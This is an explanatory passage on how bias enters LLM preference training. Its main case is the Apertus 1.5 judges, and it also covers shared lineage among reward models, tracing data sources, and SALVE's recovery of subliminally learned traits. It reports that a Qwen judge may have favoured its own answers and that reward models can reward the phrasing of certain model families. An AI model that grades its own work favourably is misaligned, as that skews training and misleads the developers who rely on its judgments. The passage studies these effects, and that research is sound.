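For version 1.5, released in October 2026, the team replaced Skywork's model in preference training with two LLM judges (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026, *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*). Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 labelled a fixed set of pairs for the 70-billion-parameter model. Qwen3.6-27B then scored new answers from both sizes of Apertus during training. On RewardBench 2, Qwen3.6-27B gets 76.5 with the team's grading prompt, below the Skywork model's 84.1.

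For the fixed set, 24 models each answered every prompt. The larger judge graded the answers from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following, and the team paired the answers with the highest and lowest average grades. The four grades were strongly correlated (0.84 to 0.92), so they behaved much like a single measure of quality. For the later stage, the team kept only helpfulness.

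Preference training no longer had separate scorers for ordinary and controversial prompts. Instead, the team added a short final stage in which Qwen3.6-27B read the charter and wrote feedback on answers to 8,354 safety prompts. The team used this stage only for the smaller model because it had reduced the larger model's maths ability in tests, a problem they later traced to a mismatched tokenizer setting. The larger model's preference training therefore relied on general judges for every topic.

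The larger judge may also have favoured its own writing. It was one of the 24 models in the pool and supplied 21.6% of the preferred answers, where an equal share would be about 4%. Xu and colleagues say they can't rule out self-preference. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B had a slightly higher average grade but supplied only 16.2%. Qwen models made up half the pool and supplied 76% of the preferred answers but only 14% of the rejected ones.

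The larger Qwen models are strong, so quality probably explains much of this. But a model trained on these pairs learns to prefer Qwen's style along with its quality. *One Bias After Another* warns of a similar effect in reward models, which can give higher scores to phrasing typical of certain model families. Those families dominate the widely used open preference datasets, so any reward model trained on those datasets is likely to share the bias. The Apertus team has published its pairs, so others can now train on them.

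### Tracing a model's lineage

Repeated filtering is more likely to compound a bias when the scorers are related, and many open reward models are. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, for example, is a Llama model trained on most of Skywork's 2024 preference pairs, including pairs with Llama-written prompts from Magpie. GPT-4o judged how strong each preference was. *CoT-Self-Instruct* used INF-ORM to choose target answers, so Llama, the Skywork data and GPT-4o could all have influenced which answers it kept.

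Other reward models were also trained partly on Skywork's preference pairs. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* examined two, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, that were trained on 632,000 pairs and then on Skywork's. If someone filters data with Skywork's model and checks the result with INF-ORM or one of these two, the evaluation is partly circular because the models share training data.

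Chatbots can also share a source of preferences. Of the four that Ryan and colleagues studied, three learned from GPT-4's preferences, and two of those used the same dataset, UltraFeedback. Users can find this out because the developers named their data. The fourth, Llama 2 Chat, learned from human preferences that Meta hasn't published. None of the developers released their pretraining data. Ryan and colleagues also note that OpenAI reported the demographics of the annotators for InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, but that most human-written preference datasets since then lack this information.

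Later users can sometimes trace where a tilt came from, as Ryan and colleagues did with Tulu 2. Its developers had meant to train it on English, but it answered questions unusually well in other languages. Ryan and colleagues used a language-identification program and found that 13% of the examples in its fine-tuning data were not in English. Most of these came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The unplanned data had improved the model, and the researchers could find the source because the data were public.

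Hidden traits can sometimes be traced too. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* introduces SALVE, a method that searches for a prompt describing what a model has learned from its data. SALVE identified the traits that logit-linear selection had passed on, but almost always returned generic prompts for randomly chosen pairs.

Documentation helps only if people read it and act on it. The LAION-Aesthetics image filter was trained partly on Simulacra Aesthetic Captions, a set of AI-generated pictures rated by volunteers. Ferbach and colleagues point to a warning in the dataset's documentation that the raters lacked diversity and came mostly from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. Developers still used the filter widely. The warning also doesn't identify which pictures the filter will remove.

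To measure how strongly a filter favoured a trait, an outsider needs the discarded examples as well as the ones the developer kept. The Apertus 1.5 team has published the full pool behind its preference pairs, with about 6.2 million graded answers, so anyone can compare how often a trait appears in the whole pool, among the preferred answers and among the rejected ones.
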